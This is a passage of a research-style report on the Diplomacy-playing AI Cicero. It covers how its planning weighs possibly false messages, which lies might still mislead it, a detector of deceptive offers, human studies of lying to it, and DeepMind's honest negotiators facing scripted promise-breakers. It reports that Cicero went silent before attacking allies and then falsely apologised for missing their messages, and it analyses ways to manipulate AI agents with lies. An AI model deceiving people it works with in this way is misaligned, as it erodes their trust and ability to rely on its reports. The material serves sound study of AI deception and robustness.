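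Replacing the imitation agents with Ciceros would keep a test from rewarding message volume, but the test could still miss a real improvement in dialogue, because better messages don't seem to raise scores against Ciceros. Against six Ciceros, Cicero scored 14.5% without intents or filters and 14.3% with both, which fits the result that Wongkamjan and colleagues got with random messages.

Two expert players, who were also among Cicero's developers, rated messages in 126 situations without knowing which model had written each one. They judged 37% of the messages written with intents to be high quality, compared with 29% of those written without intents. This difference did not appear with either group of opponents.

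Another option is to measure coordination directly. In games with people, the developers compared Cicero's final orders with the orders it would have given before any conversation that turn. Talking raised the number of supported moves that Cicero successfully coordinated with another player from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for the human players. Messages that don't change anyone's orders don't raise this score, but a higher volume of messages still could if chatter makes a partner more willing to help.

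*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) still uses the one-against-six design, with each language model playing 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a smaller language model. Devstral-Small is a general chat model without special training on Diplomacy, so it may not share the imitation agents' weakness. But a high score could partly reflect a style of talking that works on this one model. Rerunning the benchmark with scripted small talk would be a simple way to check.

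Outside games, developers who test customer-service agents with simulated customers face a similar problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models playing the customer. The simulated customers were too cooperative, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. These simulators can also make an agent look better than it is, although they are not imitation agents in the sense used here.

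### The cost of ignoring messages

An agent that ignored all messages would be unaffected by chatter, but it would score worse. When Cicero neither wrote messages nor considered any in its planning, it scored 10.8% against six imitation agents and 10.5% against six Ciceros. Both scores are below an equal one-seventh share (14.3%), even though its opponents in the second case had the same planning ability.

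These figures combine the effects of not listening and not speaking. Against imitation agents, the developers also tested a Cicero that listened but did not speak, and it scored 13.7%. Listening therefore added about 3 points to a silent agent's score, though with these margins the true gain could be close to zero. Listening may help more when the agent also speaks, since it can then ask for support and hear the answer. The developers did not test an agent that spoke but ignored the replies.

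Against six Ciceros, normal Cicero scored 3.8 points more than the version that neither sent nor read messages, so communicating helped even among opponents that extra messages barely affected. Cicero can read messages with little risk because its planning also considers whether a move is in its own interest.

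## How Cicero's planning weighs messages against interests

Cicero's planning also starts from an imitation model that predicts what people would do after the conversation so far, so a false message can still distort the starting point. The planning then shifts probability toward moves with a higher expected value for the player who makes them. The less likely a move is in the model's prediction, the higher its expected value must be for planning to make it likely.

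The planning method, piKL, comes from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to build agents that play well and also play like people. The paper first combined an imitation model with look-ahead search in chess and Go. Adding search improved predictions of human moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated about 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals, probably because people also plan ahead. With some settings, the combination also beat the imitation model alone in more than 90% of games. For Diplomacy without messages, Jacob and colleagues developed piKL, which predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did and played much better.

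### The penalty for departing from human play

piKL treats each turn as a small game of its own. It starts from an anchor policy τ, which gives the probability that a person in a player's place would choose each possible set of orders. In Cicero, the anchor policy comes from a language model that predicts orders from the board, past orders and the conversation, so any message can change it.

piKL then assumes that each player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximize

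Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

uᵢ is the player's expected share of the final score, given how the others play. The second term penalizes departures from the anchor policy, and the anchor strength λ sets how large the penalty is. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of πᵢ(a) log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)) over all the player's moves a, where a move is a full set of orders. It is zero when the two policies agree, and large when the player often chooses moves with low probability under the anchor policy.

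Each player's best policy depends on what the others do, so piKL works toward a solution in rounds. In round t, it does the following for each player:

1. It calculates Q(a), the average score that move a would have earned against the others' play in earlier rounds.
2. It gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).
3. It mixes these probabilities into the player's running average, where the new round has a weight of 1/t.

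Each time a move's advantage over an alternative grows by λ, the odds of choosing it over that alternative grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Players do what the anchor policy predicts when λ is very large, and choose the move with the highest expected value when it is very small.

### A false message in numbers

Suppose a false message leaves the anchor policy with 85% on a bad move and 10% on a good one. The good move is worth 0.05 more, or five percentage points of the final score. Leaving aside the other moves, the odds of the good move after planning are

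(0.10 / 0.85) × exp(0.05/λ).

With λ = 0.01 these odds are about 17 to 1, so the good move gets about 95%. With λ = 0.3 it gets only about 12%, barely more than the 10.5% it would get from imitation alone. The table below repeats the calculation for other values of λ and for good moves with a smaller or larger advantage:

| Anchor strength λ | Good move worth 0.01 more | Worth 0.05 more | Worth 0.10 more |
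|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.003 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 24% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 14% | 38% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 16% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| Average of the six | 40% | 60% | 69% |

These six values are approximately the ones Cicero uses to predict how people will play. To choose its own orders, it takes the single move with the highest value of

uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) + λ log τᵢ(a), with λ = 0.003.

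In the example, the bad move starts with an advantage of 0.003 × log(0.85/0.10), or about 0.0064. The good move wins once it is worth about that much more, which is less than one percentage point of the final score.

The same formula limits how much value Cicero can lose, by its own estimate, because of a distorted anchor policy. Even if a message led the anchor policy to give the good move a probability of 0.1% and the bad one 85%, Cicero would choose the bad move only if their estimated values differed by less than about 0.02.

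Cicero keeps λ above zero because a small penalty for departing from the anchor policy makes it prefer moves that fit the conversation when several have similar values, according to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. An agent that broke its agreements for tiny gains would soon run out of allies. Diplodocus, which plays without conversation, used a λ of only 0.0001 for its own moves after the first turn.

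### Why the anchor strength varies

Nobody knows in advance how closely an opponent will follow the human prediction, so Cicero draws λ at random in each round of planning from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Bakhtin and colleagues, who introduced this variant as DiL-piKL, suggest treating each value as a type of player. A player with a high λ does roughly what people usually do after such a conversation, while one with a low λ pursues its own score. Cicero's developers wanted plans that would work against both types.

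Mixing types also allows for more surprising moves. With a single λ, the probability of a move falls exponentially with the expected value the player loses by making it, but with several values of λ, some players still make the move because people often do.

Results in no-press Diplomacy favor this approach over finding the best reply to an imitation model. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a best-reply agent called BRBot, which averaged 18% in a varied population of agents, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%. They suggest that BRBot had adapted too closely to the imitation model, including to blunders that people are less likely to make. The gap was smaller against people, at 23% compared with 26% and 27%, and could be due to chance.

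Cicero also adjusts λ to the position, multiplying it by

(1/0.05) × √(Var + 0.01²),

where Var is the variance of the player's estimated score over 100 simulated continuations to the next turn with negotiation. A typical standard deviation at the start of the game is 0.05, which gives a factor of about 1. At 0.10 the factor is about 2, and it can never fall below 0.2. The developers had noticed informally that people seem to react less to a given difference in value when the position is volatile or uncertain. A two-point advantage matters less to a player who may gain or lose ten points either way.

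Human players use many different openings. Cicero multiplies every λ by ten on the first turn, which makes its predictions and its own play similarly varied.

Both adjustments probably give false messages more influence in some positions. If they apply to Cicero's own λ of 0.003, as the supplement's wording suggests, the good move in the example would have to be worth 0.064 more on the first turn, ten times the usual amount. The first-turn increase would not apply to the Norway position, where false thanks misled the imitation model, because that position comes after England's opening.

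### Predicting one player at a time

Diplomacy conversations are private, which makes it hard to plan for all seven players at once. If Cicero plays Italy and tells Austria that it will move to Venice, its predictions should not have France reacting to that message. So Cicero runs piKL separately with each of the other six players. Both players in a pair start from anchor policies that reflect their conversation. A faster model predicts the remaining five players' orders without reading any messages. After 256 rounds, Cicero has a prediction for the other player in the pair.

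These six predictions miss some agreements that Cicero can't see. If Germany has privately promised to support a French move, for instance, the separate predictions will often pair that support with a different French move. Cicero corrects for this by sampling 1,000 combinations of moves and giving each one the weight

probability of the combination under the joint model / product of the players' separate probabilities under the same model.

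Cicero therefore gives more weight to combinations that fit together, such as a move and the matching support, and then chooses its own move against this weighted mixture.

A message can change the anchor policy for Cicero's own move, as the false thanks did, but this effect is weak because λ is only 0.003. A message can also change what Cicero expects others to do, as a false promise would. This effect can be much stronger, since some of the player types that Cicero considers nearly always do what their messages suggest.

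### England's three replies

An example in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* shows both effects. Cicero plays France and is fighting England, although both would benefit from peace. Cicero has just proposed that they stop, so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The developers tried three replies:

- **England agrees.** It offers to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero now gives an English retreat to the North Sea a probability of 85%. It withdraws its fleet as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast.
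- **England refuses.** It writes that France has been fighting it all game and that it can't trust France. Cicero expects an attack with a probability of about 90%, keeps its armies on the coast and sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh.
- **England asks for too much.** It offers to leave the Channel if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws its fleet but leaves the armies where they are, because vacating both places would make it too vulnerable.

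The third reply, in which Cicero accepted only the part of the proposal that suited it, is the best evidence that planning can help Cicero resist a message. An agent trained only to imitate people might have gone along with the whole proposal, since people often do what they have just discussed.

The first reply shows how much Cicero still relies on what others tell it. One friendly sentence changed its prediction from an attack to a retreat. A lying England could have sent the same sentence, and Cicero would have withdrawn in the same way. Its only protection was its estimate that keeping the peace also benefited England. That may be a sensible basis for trust, but the example does not test what happens when England breaks its word.

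### Weighing its own messages

Cicero uses the same method to decide what to send. For each message it might send, it recalculates everyone's predicted moves, and it discards messages that would lower the expected score of its own plan. In 127 situations, experts compared a message that had passed this filter with one that had not, and they preferred the filtered message 62% of the time.

Because Cicero's messages generally match its plans, the filter can leave it with nothing to send before an attack. Zijlstra, the expert who helped develop Cicero, explains in *AI Finds A Way* that every honest message would have warned the victim, so Cicero stopped writing. On the next turn, it often apologized for not seeing the other player's message in time. Players often accepted this excuse and kept working with Cicero, at least the first time.

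The excuse was false, which shows a limit of this kind of control. Cicero's planning ties its messages to its intended moves but does little to check other statements. An attentive opponent could also learn to treat sudden silence as a warning.

### Does planning eliminate the weakness?

The supplement states that Cicero's planning "eliminates this weakness" in the Norway example, but does not report what the full system did after the false thanks. After the message, Belgium had a probability of 85% and Norway at most 15%. Under the formula for Cicero's own move, if Norway had the full 15%, Cicero would still go there as long as it was worth at least 0.005 more than Belgium. If Norway had only 1%, it would have to be worth about 0.013 more. These thresholds are low, so the claim is plausible. But if Cicero considered the two moves equally good, the false message would still decide between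 them.

"Eliminates" is therefore too strong as a general claim. Planning should keep a message from leading Cicero to make a move that it rates as a serious mistake. The simulated games are consistent with this narrower claim, because sending far more messages barely helped an opponent against six Ciceros, but those games tested the effect of message volume, not of lies.

The theoretical results for DiL-piKL do not guarantee anything about liars in a seven-player game either. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that a player who uses DiL-piKL will do almost as well in the long run as with any fixed policy, if the score includes the penalty for leaving the anchor policy. They also prove that the policies converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. But a false message changes the anchor policy, so these results would then describe good play anchored to a misleading prediction.

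False promises are harder to deal with than false thanks. Cicero predicts that a player will break a promise if people often do so after such a conversation, or if breaking it benefits the player. It never classifies the message itself as true or false. The table above illustrates this if the "bad" move stands for keeping a promise and the "good" move for betrayal. If betrayal gains the other player nothing, Cicero gives it a probability of 10.5%, the same as imitation would. The probability rises to 40% for a gain of 0.01 and to 60% for a gain of 0.05. Even at 0.10 it is only 69%, because the player types with a high λ still mostly keep their word.

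Nobody has tested systematically which lies still work, but Cicero's design suggests several that might. The simplest steers Cicero from one move to another of nearly equal value. Cicero loses little each time, though the losses could add up. A game that ends in 1908 has 16 turns with negotiation, so losses of 0.0064 on every one would total about ten percentage points. An opponent would rarely find an opportunity every turn, so the real loss should be much smaller.

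A false report about a third player may also mislead Cicero. If Austria falsely warns Cicero about a Turkish attack, Austria has promised nothing, so Cicero can't check whether Austria would profit from breaking its word. The warning's effect depends on which conversations Cicero uses. The main paper describes predictions of each player as based on Cicero's conversation with that player, which would keep Austria's warning out of the prediction for Turkey even if the warning were true. The supplement describes the underlying model as taking all of Cicero's conversations as input, so the warning could still affect the anchor policy for Cicero's own move.

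The most serious gap may be in the value function, the network that estimates how good each position is. Every estimate of whether a betrayal is worthwhile depends on it, but its inputs are only the board and recent orders, not the messages. It can't account for the fact that England has promised Russia an attack next year, or that a player has sworn revenge and no longer cares about the score. Cicero also uses conversations only to reason about the current turn's moves, so it does not plan for how a betrayal will affect a relationship later. It might therefore predict a player who breaks promises out of spite, or according to a fixed rule, less accurately than one who lies to gain an advantage.

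The value function does take some account of private agreements. Cicero's developers trained it in self-play with a variant called CoShar piKL, which uses one anchor policy for all seven players' moves together:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Σᵢ Qᵢ(aᵢ)/λ).

Here, a is a combination of all seven players' moves. Human allies tend to make moves that fit together, and the joint policy preserves this pattern even though the self-play games contain no conversation. With 35 options per player, there are more than 10 billion combinations, so the developers used a sample-based approximation.

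Which value function scored higher depended on the opponents. Against six imitators that coordinated their moves, an agent with the new value function scored 55%, while one trained on the assumption that players act independently scored 47%. Among agents that did act independently, the new agent scored 22% and the older one 26%. The value estimates are good when opponents behave as they did in training, but a deceptive opponent may try to behave differently.

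### Using Cicero's estimates to flag deceptive offers

If Cicero's value function can identify when a betrayal would benefit the betrayer, it might also help people spot lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this on the human games in which players had marked their own lies. Their detector, CTRL-D, looks for offers that are too good to be true.

CTRL-D first translates a message into a formal description of the moves it proposes. Suppose player j asks player i to make the move âᵢ and promises to make âⱼ in return. Let aᵢ be what player i would otherwise do and aⱼ a move with which player j could betray the agreement. Cicero's value function then provides three numbers:

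- Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ), the victim's gain from accepting if the offer is honest.
- Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ), the victim's loss if the other player breaks the promise.
- Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ), the deceiver's gain from having the victim accept.

In one example, Austria begs Italy to support its unit in Serbia against Turkey, but wants to take Trieste, where the supporting Italian unit would be. Bait is 0.054, because helping an honest Austria would be better for Italy than attacking Vienna. Switch is 0.102, so Italy would risk about twice as much as it hoped to gain. Edge is 0.011.

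A small neural network combines these numbers with a representation of the message's wording and estimates the probability of a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained it on 344 messages with proposals and other details that experts had annotated, plus 1,500 others. They tested it on 1,000 further messages, of which 80 were lies. In the results, precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the method flagged:

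| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D with the translations corrected by hand | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| CTRL-D, only on messages that explicitly propose moves | 86.8% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing promised moves with Cicero's predictions | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Earlier neural network using the conversation and the players' strength | 26.3% | 17.1% |
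| Human players' own suspicions | 25.2% | 20.3% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages and was right about 19. It caught about the same share of lies as human players, with far fewer false alarms. Llama, a small general-purpose language model, flagged nearly half of all messages when asked directly. It tended to treat any difference between a proposal and Cicero's predicted orders as a sign of lying, although a player usually has several reasonable moves.

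Twenty flagged messages are too few to establish a precision of 95%. The test set also had a higher share of lies (8%) than the full collection of games (just under 5%), which makes high precision easier. In a second test on the much larger collection of webDiplomacy games, CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers judged 72.7% of these to be deceptive. The second Llama method reached 28.2% on the same test. The reviewers compared promises with final orders, so they may have counted some honest changes of plan as lies.

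It is also unclear how much of CTRL-D's success comes from Cicero's estimates. No baseline uses the same network without the three estimates, so the wording of the messages may account for part of the result. Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed in the first test, 41 contained no proposal that it could translate into moves, so Cicero's estimates could not help detect them. The other 20 had translation errors.

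In the one false alarm in that test, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian maneuver if Russia kept its Baltic fleet on the defense of Sweden. Germany kept its promise, even though it could have gained in the short term by breaking it. An agent that predicts betrayal whenever the other player would benefit from it will sometimes distrust a reliable ally, and Cicero's own planning shares this risk.

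CTRL-D would probably not flag the false thanks from the Norway example, because Russia offers England nothing in return and the move to Belgium need not look attractive. Cicero can still reject the move without detecting the lie, as long as Norway is clearly worth more than Belgium.

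## Human players who lied to Cicero and tried to persuade it

Cicero's design suggests which lies might work on it, but only games with people can show whether players find those lies. Most of the evidence comes from a 2022 online league, where Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing an AI, and from a later study, where players knew they were facing one and marked their own lies.

### The anonymous league

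Cicero played 40 league games against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the score, which left an average of 12.4% for each of the other six players. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Cicero came second among the 19 participants who played five or more games. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Some of those it received were surely lies, since lying is common in Diplomacy, but nobody recorded which ones. The league results therefore show that Cicero does well amid an ordinary amount of lying, but not how it reacted to any particular lie.

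The league also hid usernames during games, so a player who noticed that Cicero fell for a certain kind of promise could not easily find Cicero again in the next game and repeat the trick.

Cicero's developers did not tell opponents which games included an AI until the research was over, although the website tells its users that it takes part in AI research. The developers wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected people to treat a known AI differently. In their earlier experiments without dialogue, several players said they tried to identify the agent so they could attack it, though they often couldn't tell which player it was. If everyone attacks the AI because it is an AI, its score is a poor measure of how well it negotiates. During the 40 league games, no message indicated that anyone thought they were playing with an AI, and only one player mentioned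 a suspicion in the chat after a game.

Anonymity also matters for Cicero's planning. Cicero assumes that other players expect it to follow human habits about as closely as anyone else does, but it chooses its moves with a much lower anchor strength. That assumption is reasonable when nobody knows which player is the AI. Once opponents know, they can adjust to how Cicero really plays.

### Games in which the players knew

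Wongkamjan and colleagues removed this protection in their 2024 study. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each. People filled 69 of the 168 seats, and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them beforehand that an AI would take part. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in the league.

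Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered their planned moves. They then labeled every message they sent as a truth, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as a truth or a lie. The researchers logged the moves Cicero was planning internally, so they could compare what each player intended before talking, what they said and what they did.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so if every seat had had the same chance, it would have won about 14 games, and it would have won 20 or more only about 1% of the time. Cicero's lead over people was largest as Austria, where it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers and people with 1.0. As Italy, people did almost as well as Cicero (3.9 against 4.1).

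Cicero's wins are weak evidence of whether an individual copy was easy to fool. A typical game had four copies, so a person could deceive one, take its territory and still lose to another.

The players also guessed which opponents were Ciceros. Their average F-score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.58 after the first turn with moves to 0.81 at the end of the game. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify the bot. But roughly two thirds of each person's opponents were Ciceros, so if the score measures how well people picked these out, someone who called every opponent a bot would also have scored about 0.8. The players' lies are better evidence that they could tell bots from humans.

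### How often people lied

People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to other people. That is 5.3% of the messages they sent to Cicero and 2.0% of those they sent to other people, a ratio of about 2.7. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both counts by all 7,395 messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%, a ratio of about six. Their ratio is larger because people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as they wrote to other people.

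The table shows these recalculated rates along with two other measures from the study. (The study's counts by recipient add up to slightly more than its total, so the rates are approximate.)

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Marked as lies by the sender | Broken commitments detected | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (5.3%) | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
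| Person to person | 2,276 | 45 (2.0%) | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

Broken commitments here include cases where a player agreed to a request but did not carry it out. To find them, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into a formal notation for their meaning, then compared the moves it extracted with the final orders.

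People lied to Cicero more often, but they did not break more of their detected commitments to it. They broke slightly fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason for the mismatch is that many lies are about relationships. In one game, a person playing Italy deceptively told a Cicero playing Turkey that they were open to working together against Austria. The program used to detect commitments could not catch this lie because it promised no particular move. The program was also wrong about half the time when it reported a broken commitment (precision 0.51, recall 0.71), and some of the broken commitments it correctly reported were honest changes of plan.

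The players' own labels are also hard to interpret. Experts checked messages from four of the games and agreed with only 3 of the 75 that senders had marked as lies. They also found 13 lies among the unmarked messages. The senders may still have been right, since the experts didn't know their intentions. However, the instructions let players mark anything they felt was deceptive, including hedging about an alliance, so many of the 273 "lies" to Cicero may have been mild evasions not meant to make it do anything.

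People were poor at spotting lies themselves. They suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages they received from other people, but these included only five of the 45 real lies, and random guessing would have found about three. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages, twice the rate for messages from people, although Cicero broke commitments to them about half as often as other people did. Being harder to fool than a person is therefore a low standard, at least when a lie has to be recognized from the message.

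### Resistance or poor listening

Wongkamjan and colleagues count a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move without having planned it before the conversation. People and Cicero each attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages. People's suggestions persuaded other people 21.1% of the time and Cicero 8.6%.

These percentages correspond to roughly 35 successes in 410 attempts on Cicero and 38 in 180 attempts on people. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it has several possible explanations.

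Cicero may resist suggestions because it compares them with its own interests when planning, which would be the encouraging explanation. It often starts from a good plan, so many suggestions should fail this comparison.

Alternatively, Cicero may respond poorly to messages in general, and so miss good offers too. Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, leans toward this explanation. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) quotes him as saying that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". The participants' survey answers also suggest this. Of 42 responses, 52% disagreed that the player was able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for plans with other players.

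In the example of England's three replies, one sentence made Cicero withdraw its fleet, so May's description can't always be true. Cicero reacts to some messages, but the persuasion rate only indirectly measures how often it does so in ordinary games.

People may also have made suggestions to Cicero that were worse for the recipient than those they made to each other. People who suspect they are talking to a bot may put less effort into their proposals or ask for more than a person would accept. The higher rate of lying fits this explanation. But when the sender was another Cicero, Cicero still accepted fewer suggestions than people did (7.0% against 10.9%), so the quality of people's suggestions is unlikely to be the only reason.

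The study's measure of persuasion could also exaggerate the difference. A person may enter a rough plan before thinking much about the turn and then change it several times, and some of those changes will match a suggestion by coincidence. Cicero starts with a computed plan, and if that plan already includes the move an ally is about to suggest, the suggestion can't count as persuasion even if Cicero would have followed it. Comparing the rates with how often players switched to moves nobody had suggested would help separate persuasion from ordinary changes of mind.

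Detection errors are a smaller problem. The persuasion detector had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72 on a sample of about 4,800 messages. Errors that were equally common for every pair of players would raise or lower all the rates together and leave the comparison intact. But the detector may miss more persuasion between humans, because it looks back only one message and so misses plans that players work out over a long conversation. People may have more such conversations with each other than with Cicero.

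Ciceros did about as well when they exchanged random messages as when they exchanged their normal ones. An agent that ignores messages would get these results, and so would one that reads them and rejects bad advice. The results don't suggest that Cicero gains much from hearing sensible proposals, but this is uncertain because every talking Cicero had just two possible partners, chosen at random, who might be on the other side of the map. The margin of error also allows for a benefit of almost a fifth of an average player's supply centers.

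### Whether the lies did any damage

The persuasion rate counts honest advice and manipulation in the same way. If England truthfully tells Cicero that Russia has left Sweden open and Cicero takes it, the study records a success for England, and Cicero is better off too. A lie that persuades Cicero to leave a border undefended also counts as one success. So even if the rate is low, a few lies may have badly damaged Cicero's position.

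A lie can also work by keeping the victim from changing a bad plan. In their later paper on detecting deception, Wongkamjan and colleagues describe a game in which France believed that Italy would move an army to Munich. The army did not go there, and France lost Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany. France could have defended Burgundy if it had seen through the lie. If France had already been planning to leave Burgundy open, the 2024 study's measure would have recorded no persuasion, because the lie did not change France's plan.

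Researchers could answer this question better with the records from the 24 games than with the published rates. The records include the lies that people marked, Cicero's plans and its final orders. Researchers could rerun Cicero's planning with and without each of the 273 marked lies, then use its value function to estimate how much the change in its orders hurt its position, given the moves the other players actually made. For lies about relationships, they would also have to look at later turns, when the liar might exploit Cicero's trust. This would distinguish between lies that Cicero ignored, lies that it believed without harm and lies that lost it territory.

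Even such an analysis would cover only the lies that these players happened to tell. They were trying to play Diplomacy, with many messages to read and ten minutes a turn. Nobody paid them to search for a trick that would work on Cicero repeatedly, and the most experienced attackers of other game programs needed far more practice than a single evening. The study is good evidence that Cicero withstands ordinary, improvised lying, but much weaker evidence of how it would fare against an opponent who has studied it.

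### Playing against Cicero's habits

Markus Zijlstra, the expert who helped develop Cicero, came closer to being such an opponent. In a 90-minute video, *Expert Diplomacy Player vs CICERO AI* (2022), he plays a complete game against six Ciceros, showing all the messages and commenting on the game. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has also played Diplomacy online, analyzes this game in *On the Diplomacy AI*.

Zijlstra played Russia. Early in the game, Austria did not answer one turn, so Zijlstra suspected an attack and broke an agreement to keep Galicia empty. The resulting war almost destroyed Russia. According to Mowshowitz, from about 1904 Zijlstra stopped playing as if against people and started asking what a bot would do, and Russia's position improved a lot.

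The main weakness Mowshowitz describes is that Cicero hardly retaliates. A betrayed person may spend the rest of the game making sure the traitor loses. The Ciceros sometimes threatened this, for example by talking about handing their supply centers to another player, but mostly did not follow through. An opponent who knows this can betray them whenever the board position allows it.

The likely cause is the same planning that protects Cicero from false messages. Revenge usually weakens the avenger's own position, so planning makes Cicero less likely to choose it, even if the imitation model has learned that people take revenge. This is sensible in the short run because the territory is already lost. But fear of revenge helps stop players from betraying each other. In the anonymous league, Cicero benefited from this fear without having to take revenge, since its opponents had to assume that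 it might hold a grudge like any other player. Wongkamjan and colleagues similarly suggest that people told the extra lies in their games because they believed Cicero would not hold a grudge.

Mowshowitz also points out that an opponent could ask Cicero about its plans every turn. Because Cicero's messages follow its current plan, the answers should be unusually informative. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, as saying that Cicero never intentionally backstabs but sometimes changes its mind. The most useful time to ask would therefore be just before the deadline, when Cicero has little time to revise its plan.

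People disagree about how well this would work. May told Lee that Cicero's messages do not reflect what it is doing, in which case asking would be pointless. The study's figures fit Lewis's description better, because the program found broken commitments in less than 1% of Cicero's messages. But that percentage is of all messages, most of which contain no commitment to break. The filter on Cicero's messages may also block its reply to an opponent who asks about an attack. Silence is not a reliable warning, though. Zijlstra took Austria's silence for a threat, but Mowshowitz thinks it was probably a bug.

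One game by one of Cicero's own developers can't establish how much these habits help an opponent. Mowshowitz credits part of Russia's recovery to luck, including a well-timed Italian attack on Austria and a guess that could have gone either way. The 24 later games also suggest that knowing about the bot is not enough to beat it. Those players could have betrayed Cicero without much fear of revenge, and some had faced it before, but Cicero still won most of the time.

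Gray and colleagues had two experts each play a series of games, without messages, against six copies of the same agent. A better test of Cicero would repeat this design with and without messages, to show how much of the experts' advantage came from talking. The experts would need time to study Cicero, permission to reuse any trick they found, and payment based on their average score. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

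## Scripted promise-breakers against negotiating Diplomacy agents

People improvise their lies, which makes it hard to measure how much a player gains by breaking a promise. A program can break promises by a fixed rule in thousands of games. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind wrote several such programs and played them against agents that negotiate honestly in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022). The honest agents did badly at first because their designers had programmed them to assume that agreements hold.

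### Contracts instead of conversation

These agents negotiate through formal proposals rather than English messages. Each proposal limits the orders both players may give on the coming turn. A contract between players i and j is a pair (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), where Rᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ is the set of orders player i may still use and Rⱼ ⊆ Aⱼ is the same for player j. Here Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the sets of all orders open to each player.

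Mutual Proposal, the simpler of two protocols, allows only one contract between any two players, a peace agreement. Under it, neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply center the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The agreement takes effect only if both players propose it.

An agent decides whether to propose peace by simulating the next turn many times, with and without the contract's restrictions. A value network estimates the agent's chance of winning from each resulting position, and the agent proposes peace if the average estimate is higher with the contract.

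In the other protocol, Propose-Choose, a contract fixes every order that both players will give. Each agent may offer one contract to each other player, then picks one from all those it has made or received. Two players have a deal only if they pick the same contract, so a greedy offer will probably lose out to someone else's. The agent therefore looks for contracts with a high Nash bargaining score,

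(dᵢ − dᵢ⁰) × (dⱼ − dⱼ⁰),

where d is a player's chance of winning under the contract and d⁰ is the chance without it. A contract that gives both players 3 percentage points scores 9, while one that gives them 5 and 1 scores only 5. A player who turns down one deal may still sign another, so the agent also simulates the bargaining between other pairs and adjusts d⁰ accordingly.

While contracts were binding, negotiators under Propose-Choose won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that couldn't negotiate. With peace contracts, they won up to 1.56 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators. With six negotiators and one outsider, a ratio of 2.49 means that each negotiator wins about 15.6% of games and the outsider 6.3%, so the ratio mostly reflects the outsider's low win rate.

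### How much the agents learned from people

The agents' orders come from networks built with the method in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020). The networks first learned to imitate about 150,000 human games, without any messages, and then improved through rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round, the program sampled possible orders for a player, simulated the next turn against sampled orders for the other six, and chose the orders with the best estimated result. The networks learned to predict these choices, and the next round started from the improved networks.

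Half of the sampled orders came from the original imitation network, so human play kept some influence, but the training did not penalize agents for departing from human play. Most of the agents' strength came from reinforcement learning. An agent trained with the best variant averaged 20.8% against six imitation agents, while one imitation agent averaged only 1.1% against six of the trained ones. The trained agents still had weaknesses unrelated to promises, as Anthony and colleagues found attackers that won up to 48% of games against them without sending any messages.

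Kramár and colleagues froze the networks and added the negotiation rules on top. The networks never receive a proposal as input. A contract works only by ruling out orders:

πᴿ(a) = π(a) / Σ π(b) if a is in R, and 0 otherwise,

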